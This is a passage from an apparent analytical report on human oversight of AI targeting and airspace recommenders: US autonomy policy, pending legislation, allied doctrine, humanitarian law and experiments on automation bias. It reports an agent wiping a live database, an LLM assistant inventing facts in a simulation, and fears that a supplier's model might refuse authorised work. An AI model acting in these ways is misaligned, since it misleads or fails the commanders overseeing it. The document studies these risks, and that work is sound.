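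Authority over updates is harder to assign. A new version may rank the same plans differently even though nobody has changed a weight. The Army describes its system as entering "continuous delivery", but did not say in its June announcement who approves a new model during a fight. The programme office is best placed to test the new version, while the commander knows whether it is a bad time to install it. Requiring both to agree would prevent a surprise change. Refusing all updates would be a mistake, since the old version may contain a known fault.

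Whoever controls the data also controls which plans the software can produce. A special forces headquarters may have good reasons to hide a helicopter's route, but the recommender could then clear a rocket through it. The integration centre needs to know at least that the airspace picture is incomplete and whom to call before firing.

Anyone on shift who sees aircraft in the wrong place should be able to suspend the system's recommendations in that headquarters. Only a named officer who knows what went wrong should be able to restore them. Someone well above division level may also withdraw a tool from every headquarters at once, which is another reason for staff to practise working by hand.

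### Agent Network and the governing of agents

In June 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, a project that could bring these problems to much larger headquarters. It consists of software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds.

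The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on Palantir software, which also underlies the department's Maven Smart System for targeting, and on products from Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents.

The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision", and it promises rigorous testing and oversight. By that description, Agent Network makes recommendations. But its settings determine which of many reports become options, and a commander can't choose an option that never appears. The announcement doesn't specify who sets an agent's access to data, who approves changes to the agent or who may switch it off. Three commands with different priorities might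 want different settings.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites an intelligence security official in the department who does not work on Agent Network. The official said that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge, and expected governing all of them to be nearly impossible. The comment is about the whole department and doesn't show a fault in Agent Network, but it matters for targeting because one office's unregistered agent might summarise reports that Agent Network then reads. An officer reviewing the final option would not know that the other agent had played a part.

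Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, cited a business whose agent wiped a live database. He said the danger was a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A year earlier, Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, had argued that language models will get some tasks wrong because the tasks need more computation than the models can perform. His argument applies most strongly to a model working alone. An agent can use ordinary software to search for conflicts, but it could give that software the wrong data.

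### A supplier's limits on military use

A supplier may want a say in how the armed forces use its product. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, relaxed its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then ordered in January 2026 that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March, he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days.

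The department's main worry was losing a capability in the middle of an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority opinion on the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges also accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. An officer with six fire requests waiting can't negotiate with a company. The department also has a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a government but not a supplier.

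Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It accused the government of retaliating against it for its views on AI safety. A supplier may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and the department can read a contractual limit before signing.

The courts have disagreed, though they were applying different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation". She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the military free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic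 beyond the contract. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law, so the department can continue removing Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

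A ban on lethal autonomous warfare would probably not cover a recommender whose plans an officer has to approve. It is less clear whether the ban would cover approval by veto, where the attack goes ahead unless the officer stops it. Under Anthropic's terms, the supplier could have objected to such an arrangement, whereas an "any lawful use" term leaves the choice to the department. Neither contract guarantees how the model will behave, since a supplier might accept every lawful use and still deliver a model whose training makes it refuse some requests. A headquarters therefore needs to test for refusals before a battle.

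### Plans from an ally's software

In a coalition, the software may also apply another country's rules. British personnel ran their own planning tool alongside the American ones in the Capstone 2025 experiment. If an American commander adopts a plan from a British tool, the order is American, but the tool may already have excluded other plans because of British limits.

NATO and the United States define a target differently. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, includes any area, object, person or group against which forces can create an effect, including a change of attitude. The United States recorded a narrower definition, in which a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the threat, and reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO targeting. A tool built on NATO's definition might list a town's residents as the target of a radio broadcast, while one built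 on the American definition might leave them out.

Germany raised a problem with no-strike lists in NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an earlier edition. A place may be on the list because the law protects it or because the alliance made a policy choice, so Germany wanted it clear that attacking a listed place is not always illegal. If software stores both kinds of entry under one "no-strike" label, the commander can't tell whether a higher headquarters could lift the restriction or whether nobody can. Italy recorded a different reservation, that the requirement to positively identify a target during the execution phase applies only to targets attacked at short notice. An Italian tool might therefore skip a check that an ally expects.

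Allies also differ in their equipment. In NATO's 2024 airspace doctrine, Denmark and the Netherlands noted that they had not fully introduced Mode 5, a secure system for identifying friendly aircraft. A recommender that requires a Mode 5 reply to classify an aircraft as friendly could label some allied aircraft as unknown.

A commander who receives an ally's plan needs to know which country's rules shaped it, but the ally may keep its rules of engagement secret. The staff can run the plan through their own software, which should catch any breach of their own limits but won't show them any better plan that the ally's limits ruled out.

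## What do law and policy require of the human?

US policy on human control applies to weapons, and a system that recommends plans may not count as one. The law of armed conflict binds people whatever tools they use, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. An officer who wants to know how carefully to review a machine's plan therefore has to combine several sets of rules, some of which the US government is rewriting.

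### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the aim is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, such as attacks on people or things that nobody meant to attack.

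The directive never defines "appropriate". The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level of judgement changes with the setting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. This is partly reasonable, since a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles can't wait for people to discuss each one. But the phrase gives an officer in a command post no standard for judging a decision. It also describes what the design must allow, so a system with a well-designed "reject" button could meet it even if nobody ever pressed the button. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and within the law.

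The directive sorts weapons into three classes:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon system attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An **autonomous** weapon system can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once somebody has activated it.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon system is an autonomous one that lets an operator step in and stop an attack.

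A weapon's class determines how much scrutiny it gets. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as those that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, but they still need realistic testing, a legal review and trained operators.

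### Is a recommender part of a weapon?

The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". It uses the department's dictionary definition of "weapon system", which covers a weapon and the related equipment, people and services it needs to be self-sufficient. A recommender that runs on a laptop and produces a plan for an officer to read out over the radio probably falls outside that definition.

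Yet under the directive's glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon may cue possible targets to operators, prioritise the targets they select and time the shot. Recommenders do much the same work. The software's legal position depends on whether it belongs to a weapon, so connecting it to one by cable or data link could change that position even if the code stayed the same.

The table applies the definitions to the enemy launcher under the trees. The classifications are interpretations, because the directive gives no similar example.

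| Arrangement | Likely class | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The officer reads the plan and radios a battery | Not a weapon system | The directive does not apply |
| The officer selects the launcher, and a click on the plan makes a linked rocket launcher fire | Semi-autonomous | Testing, legal review and training |
| The officer selects the launcher, and the software chooses the rocket, path and moment and fires without showing a plan | Semi-autonomous | The same |
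| The software selects the launcher and fires after 30 seconds unless the officer objects | Operator-supervised autonomous | Senior review as well |
| The commander authorises attacks on "any rocket launcher", and the software finds one and fires | Autonomous | Senior review as well |

The third arrangement is the most troubling for airspace and fires. The directive separates the classes by who selects the target, and here a person did, so the system stays in the class with the lightest review. But the definition does not require anyone to see the plan, and the person who selected the target may never learn that the rocket will cross a medical helicopter's route. Testing should catch some of these dangers, because it is meant to prevent harm that commanders did not intend.

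In the last arrangement, the commander has named a type of target, and under the directive a general class of targets is not a "specific target group". A division's approved target tables also name types of target, but an intelligence officer still decides whether a particular launcher fits one of those types. If software made that decision and could also fire, the commander's table would not count as an operator's selection.

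The case is less clear when soldiers at the battery receive a digital order and fire the rocket themselves. They may know only the coordinates and so add little judgement about the target, but they do keep the software from firing on its own.

Once a recommender is part of a weapon, its screen must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Operators need clear steps for switching functions off. If the system can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Later software changes need tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. This would be demanding for software like the Army's artillery suite, which gains new features every three months. A headquarters could easily miss these requirements if it treats linking the recommender to a weapon as a routine network upgrade.

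### Proposals to update the definitions

Just Security argues for refining the directive's definitions and keeping its basic structure. One problem is how narrowly to define a "specific target group". Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation.

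The definitions also have no clear place for software that proposes courses of action. Autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon. Adding a class for recommenders would at least make someone decide which rules apply. It might be better to require testing and records for any software that proposes attacks, whether or not it can fire. The same rule would then apply when someone connects the software to a launcher. The rule would need a limit, though, or it would also cover ordinary headquarters software such as spreadsheets.

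The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline was 3 September, and by early December there was no reliable public report of a new version. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not specify how much review a person should give a recommendation, and it uses the phrase "human oversight" only in a complaint about America's competitors.

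### What the AI Acceleration Strategy changes

Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the department's AI Acceleration Strategy, which set up Agent Network, in January 2026. The strategy bears on human review mainly through its contract terms, including the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic refused. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) interprets Hegseth's order for that term as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

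The term does not remove anyone's duty to review a plan, but without supplier limits in the contract, the remaining protection comes from the law and the department's own policy, which is easier to change. The department could rewrite or waive its policy so that recommended strikes proceed unless an officer vetoes them, and no treaty explicitly requires an officer's consent.

### What Congress may add

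Congress has been trying to put much of the directive into statute, which a secretary could not rewrite alone. The obvious bill to use is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets US defence policy each year. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to worries about legal exposure if autonomous systems killed civilians with no clear human decision-maker. Liang also points to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy.

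The Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to give it some content. According to Liang and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), it would require:

- designs that let people supervise the use of force, intervene in it and end it
- a fail-safe that returns the system to manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
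- training in how to question, override or disengage the software
- two tiers of risk, each with its own required level of human judgement
- a central store of reports on failures and near misses.

*Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a summary by Rocco from an advocacy group that supports the measures, reports that the draft also calls for privacy impact assessments. The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. A separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin had allowed the secretary to waive that ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than trained people, but the committee left the waiver out. González, a critic of Slotkin's bill quoted in Responsible Statecraft, called the undefined word "appropriate" a "loophole". The committee's list narrows it but doesn't specify how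 much time an officer should have to read a plan.

The Senate draft probably covers tools that propose strikes, because its main section applies to military AI used in targeting as well as to autonomous weapons. However, the section refers to ending "the use of force by the system", which fits these tools poorly because they use no force themselves. A tool that only keeps rockets and helicopters apart might not count as targeting software, even though its mistakes can kill people.

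The House version is clearer about scope. It would have the department extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force", which plainly includes a recommender for fires. The department would have to address human responsibility, records, testing, training and intervention, but could decide most of the details. Combining the House's scope with the Senate's detail would give recommenders firmer rules than either version alone.

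Even that would leave open whether officers exercise meaningful control if they approve only the final output and never examine the data, assumptions or steps behind it, a question raised in Just Security. None of the proposals limits how many recommendations one person may handle in an hour. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

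On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on that text before it could go to the president. The committee had reported its own version on 16 June, and the House had passed its version on 22 July. The committee's December announcement does not list the AI provisions that survived, so these earlier versions are evidence of what each chamber wanted but may differ from the eventual law.

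### British, NATO and Australian wording

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the allies' wording for officers who may receive a recommendation from a partner's software.

| Who | Wording | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The right level depends on the weapon and the setting |
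| United Kingdom | "appropriate human oversight", and "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | What the person does should fit the context |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" | Somebody must be accountable for the result |
| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | Australia must review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and controls should be proportionate |

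The British rules date from November 2024, the NATO principles from 2021 (revised in 2024), and the Australian policy from March 2026. All three deal with AI in defence generally, so they cover a recommender whether or not it counts as part of a weapon. But they are less specific than the American directive about the tests a system must pass.

Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, during UN talks on autonomous weapons. Australia did not join them and has instead co-sponsored papers with the United States and Britain.

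The Cove argues that Australia has not yet turned its principles into a standard for commanders, and that in practice they work to whatever standard an ally has built into the tool. It gives the example of a hypothetical strike in which an ally's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, the commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

The article proposes five questions for that legal officer. One is whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", and another is whether Australian rules allow the strike, regardless of what the ally's rules permit. Five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each, so the staff would need to have most of the answers before the recommendation appears. For strikes with a higher risk to civilians, the article also suggests requiring a second person's approval, which would take more time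 but provide another chance to catch a mistake.

Australia's policy commits it to a legal review when it acquires a weapon, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of people in war. Scholars are debating whether a system that recommends plans needs another review when its supplier retrains or replaces the model. It probably should have one when the change could affect which strikes people see, since lawyers can learn little about how the new model ranks plans from the approval of the old one.

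### The Red Cross position on decision support

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, accepts that decision support software could help commanders protect civilians by bringing together more information than a staff could read, and it does not seek a ban. It worries, however, that people will defer to the output, particularly when rushed. The committee holds that software should support human judgement and not replace it, because the legal duties fall on people. It does want states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

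This position could mean slowing a recommender down. If an officer can't judge the danger to a farmhouse in 30 seconds, producing the plan faster doesn't solve the problem. The armed forces could reply that delay also leads to deaths when an enemy launcher is about to fire on a town. The committee's general principle does not settle how long an officer should wait.

### Duties the commander cannot hand to software

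The relevant duties come from Additional Protocol I and from customary law, which binds states through their accepted practice. The United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts the basic duties below as binding, with some differences over their exact scope.

**Distinguishing civilians.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and under Additional Protocol I they must presume that a person is a civilian if doubt remains. A detector may give a 94% probability that a shape under the trees is a rocket launcher. Even if that figure is accurate, it does not indicate who is in the farmhouse next to the launcher.

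An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. The law provides no formula for comparing the two. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a crowded town may justify more risk to civilians than destroying one that has run out of rockets.

The law requires each attack to be acceptable in its own right, but the weighted scores described earlier only compare plans with one another. The plan with the lowest total could still be unlawful if every plan on the list would do excessive harm. A hard limit on expected civilian deaths would not fix this, because five deaths might be excessive in an attack on a truck but lawful in an attack on a launcher that threatens thousands of people. Software can estimate the harm, but somebody has to decide whether the military advantage justifies it.

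Commanders must take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least keep it as low as they can. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. For example, a small guided bomb might destroy the launcher with much less danger to the farmhouse than a salvo of rockets, but the software removes the bomb from its list because it takes seven minutes longer. If the launcher is unlikely to move in that time, the officer should be considering the bomb. Hiding discarded plans can therefore create a legal problem as well as a tactical one.

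Better software may also raise the standard. A staff that needed 16 minutes to prepare a plan could reasonably say it had no time to ask the drone crew to look at the farmhouse. If the plan takes eight seconds, that excuse is much weaker unless the target is about to escape or fire.

Even after approval, an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the drone crew sees children run towards the launcher while the jet is four minutes away, the headquarters must call off or delay the attack, and the pilot must not drop the bomb if the message arrives in time. Nobody can recall an ordinary rocket, so the last check before launch matters more.

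### The reasonable commander

An honest mistake does not necessarily make an attack unlawful. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, including any further information the commander could feasibly have obtained.

In 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered widespread destruction in northern Norway because he wrongly thought Soviet forces were about to pursue his troops. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes in 1948 but acquitted him on that charge, because the danger had appeared real to him when he gave the order. The ruling protects commanders who act on a mistaken understanding of the situation, and the information on a recommender's screen can also lead to such mistakes.

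Suppose the software recommends bombing the launcher and reports no civilians nearby, but families are sheltering in the farmhouse. In one version, the tool has performed well in similar terrain, its information is ten minutes old, the drone crew sees nobody, and the launcher is raising its rockets to fire. A reasonable commander might approve the strike. Commanders have always relied on reports they can't check personally, and relying on software is not careless in itself.

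In another version, the screen shows that the information on the farmhouse is two days old, and the drone crew has just mentioned washing on a line outside. The launcher is parked and its crew is asleep, so there is time to check. An officer who approves without asking another question has probably failed to take feasible precautions. Relying on the system's all-clear is a poor defence when one radio call could have shown that it was wrong.

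In the harder case between these two, the officer has 90 seconds, no contrary report and a tool with no published error rate. The Cove says that published Australian doctrine does not settle how the legal principles apply to such a recommendation. A reasonable officer would presumably need to know how the tool performs on this kind of target, how old its data are and what it leaves out. If the army never supplied that information, much of the fault lies with the people who fielded the tool, although the officer could still refuse to approve a strike that seemed too uncertain.

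### Command responsibility and the flawed recommendation

An officer who orders a strike answers directly for that decision. Command responsibility separately makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by people under their control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Additional Protocol I words the "should have known" test somewhat more narrowly, requiring that the superior had information that should have led them to conclude that a subordinate was committing, or was about to commit, a breach.

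Software can't be a subordinate under the rule of command responsibility, because it can't commit a crime. The rule therefore does not treat a flawed recommendation like the misconduct of a soldier under the officer's command. The officer's superior is more likely than the officer to face command responsibility.

Suppose a division commander receives weekly reports showing that the night shift approves strikes on houses without opening the plans, and that its officers know families are inside. The commander praises the shift for its speed. If the officers' conduct amounts to a war crime, the commander could also be liable for having this information and doing nothing. Leaving the reports unread would not be a safe defence, because international judges have held that it can be enough that the information was available to the superior.

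A night-shift officer who carelessly clicks too quickly, but honestly believes the farmhouse is empty, may not have committed a war crime. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness. There may then be no crime for which the superior can bear command responsibility. Military law can still punish either of them for neglecting their duties, and the state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no court convicts anyone.

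Just Security notes that all these forms of responsibility still apply when armed forces use AI, but that blame is harder to assign when bad data, a wrong output, a hurried operator and weak oversight each contribute. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would name one accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. Investigators would then know where to start, but being named would not make the commander guilty of a mistake caused by a setting at the software company that the commander never saw and had no reason to suspect.

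## Do people catch a bad recommendation?

The law can hold an officer responsible for approving a bad plan, but the officer first has to notice that the plan is bad. Experimental results differ on how often people notice. Some participants followed wrong advice, others resisted good advice, and one group of Australian cadets seems to have almost entirely ignored the machine. None of these experiments had trained officers approve a full airspace and fires plan, so the evidence about planning software comes from simpler tasks and from shootdowns in which official inquiries worked out what the crews saw and did.

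### Following bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias covers two errors. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, an officer approves a rocket strike on the launcher under the trees because the software recommends it and shows no civilians nearby, even though the drone crew has just mentioned washing on a line outside the farmhouse. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software didn't flag it. If the software has no record of a medical helicopter in the valley, for instance, an officer who sees no warning may never ask what is flying there.

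Omissions are harder to study than acceptance of wrong answers, because researchers can plant a wrong answer more easily than they can measure what people failed to ask. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both errors in a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid did not announce. They also followed its wrong prompts when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

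Most recent military experiments measure only errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation. This is a large gap for planning software, because omissions made up about six in ten failures when researchers tested language models on mission analysis.

People can also reject a machine's advice when that advice is better than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A staff can have both problems, for example by ignoring a good tool on quiet days and relying on it too much when six requests arrive together.

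### When the advice about an aircraft is wrong

The largest experiment on AI advice in a national security setting involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed participants pictures of aircraft and asked them to judge from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, participants had either ten or seven seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

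People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge of AI become overconfident in it, while those with more learn its limits. However, the rates count every change of answer, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure how often people accept bad advice.

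*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) came closer to measuring how often people follow a bad recommendation. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

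Military training may explain some of this, but the experiment can't prove it, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right during practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing.

Both error rates probably understate how often bad advice overturns a good decision. The paper's counts appear to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those where the participant's first answer already matched the advice. A participant who starts with the wrong answer and gets the same wrong answer from the AI has nothing to change, yet seems to count as having resisted the advice.

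The paper's figure for algorithm aversion has the same problem. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. But only about half the trials contained correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject it almost nine times in ten. That is believable only if the figure includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

Bad advice did more damage in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, which reports two experiments in which a robot gave random advice on simulated decisions to use lethal force. Accuracy fell by about 20% in both. Participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than a judgement that someone was an enemy, so the robot's advice could stop an attack more easily than cause one. That tendency would help protect the people in the farmhouse, but it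 could endanger a town within range of the launcher if faulty software advised the officer to hold fire.

### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

The biggest experiment with military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion (the opposite of automation bias), especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

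*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. It is probably the same one, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information eliminated this difference.

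This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will automatically approve whatever a computer proposes. But it doesn't show that they catch bad recommendations. An officer who is averse to AI and rejects a fifth of its recommendations at random would also approve fewer strikes, without being any better at finding errors. The experiment also compared AI with human intelligence officers, whose reports may be wrong too. And participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching and have no other missions waiting.

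Senior American officers express similar caution. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical military uses of AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. They also trusted AI more when people kept some control over it. The survey measured officers' opinions of AI and did not test whether they could find its errors. But if human oversight makes everyone trust a system more, each person may check it less.

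The Australian cadets had the simpler job of guarding a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 short film clips of a stranger approaching and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, but what the stranger was carrying often did.

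Dobos and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes. The second reason limits how far the result applies to planning software, because an officer in a command post can't see whether a drone has left the rocket's path the way a cadet can see what is in the stranger's hands. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

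People may also feel less responsible for a decision when they share it with a machine. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. The AI's behaviour influenced their choices, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with it. A person who feels less responsible has less reason to make an extra radio call to check a recommendation.

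### The assistant that took people's eyes off the map

A recommendation can do harm even if nobody follows it. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this by the simulation company CAE with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In a simulation of a guarded site, participants sent a drone, a patrol boat, guards and an emergency vehicle to deal with intruders, attacks and false alarms. A language-model assistant connected to the simulation suggested the next step and answered typed questions.

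Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, each did the task four times, under light and heavy workloads, with and without the assistant. The heavy workload had 14 threats, some of them simultaneous. Participants investigated 83.6% of these threats without the assistant and 67.1% with it, or roughly two fewer per session. The standardised effect size was 1.57, which is very large, but with only ten people the true effect could be much smaller. The share of threats they resolved hardly changed, at 42.1% without the assistant and 41.4% with it.

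Eye tracking suggests why. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text. Under the heavy workload, the time they spent watching the simulation fell from 386 seconds to 312. They got little help from the assistant and asked it only about one substantial question per session. Its advice was mostly credible, but it had no data on where the units were, so it couldn't tell them which guard was closest.

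The assistant also invented facts. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water, and told a user that more armed units were available when there was only one. A user who knew the site could have caught either mistake.

Price and colleagues did not measure how often people accepted bad advice, so their experiment is more about distraction than automation bias. The participants were beginners, the interface was crude and the language models are now old. A newer model would probably make up less, but an airspace officer would still have to stop watching the helicopters to read a paragraph about a rocket.

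### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the sky. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. In early April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of machine and human failures. In their account, the cascade began with an error in an automated aid, and a habit of defaulting to automatic settings made it worse.

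In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path fitted the criteria. The criteria were very broad and covered many kinds of missile from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture.

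The crew believed that a missile was coming towards them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later compared the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew during the main campaign with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. With so many friendly aircraft for each real threat, even a low rate of false alarms meant that a given alarm could easily be false. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

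### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of rejecting good advice, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it.

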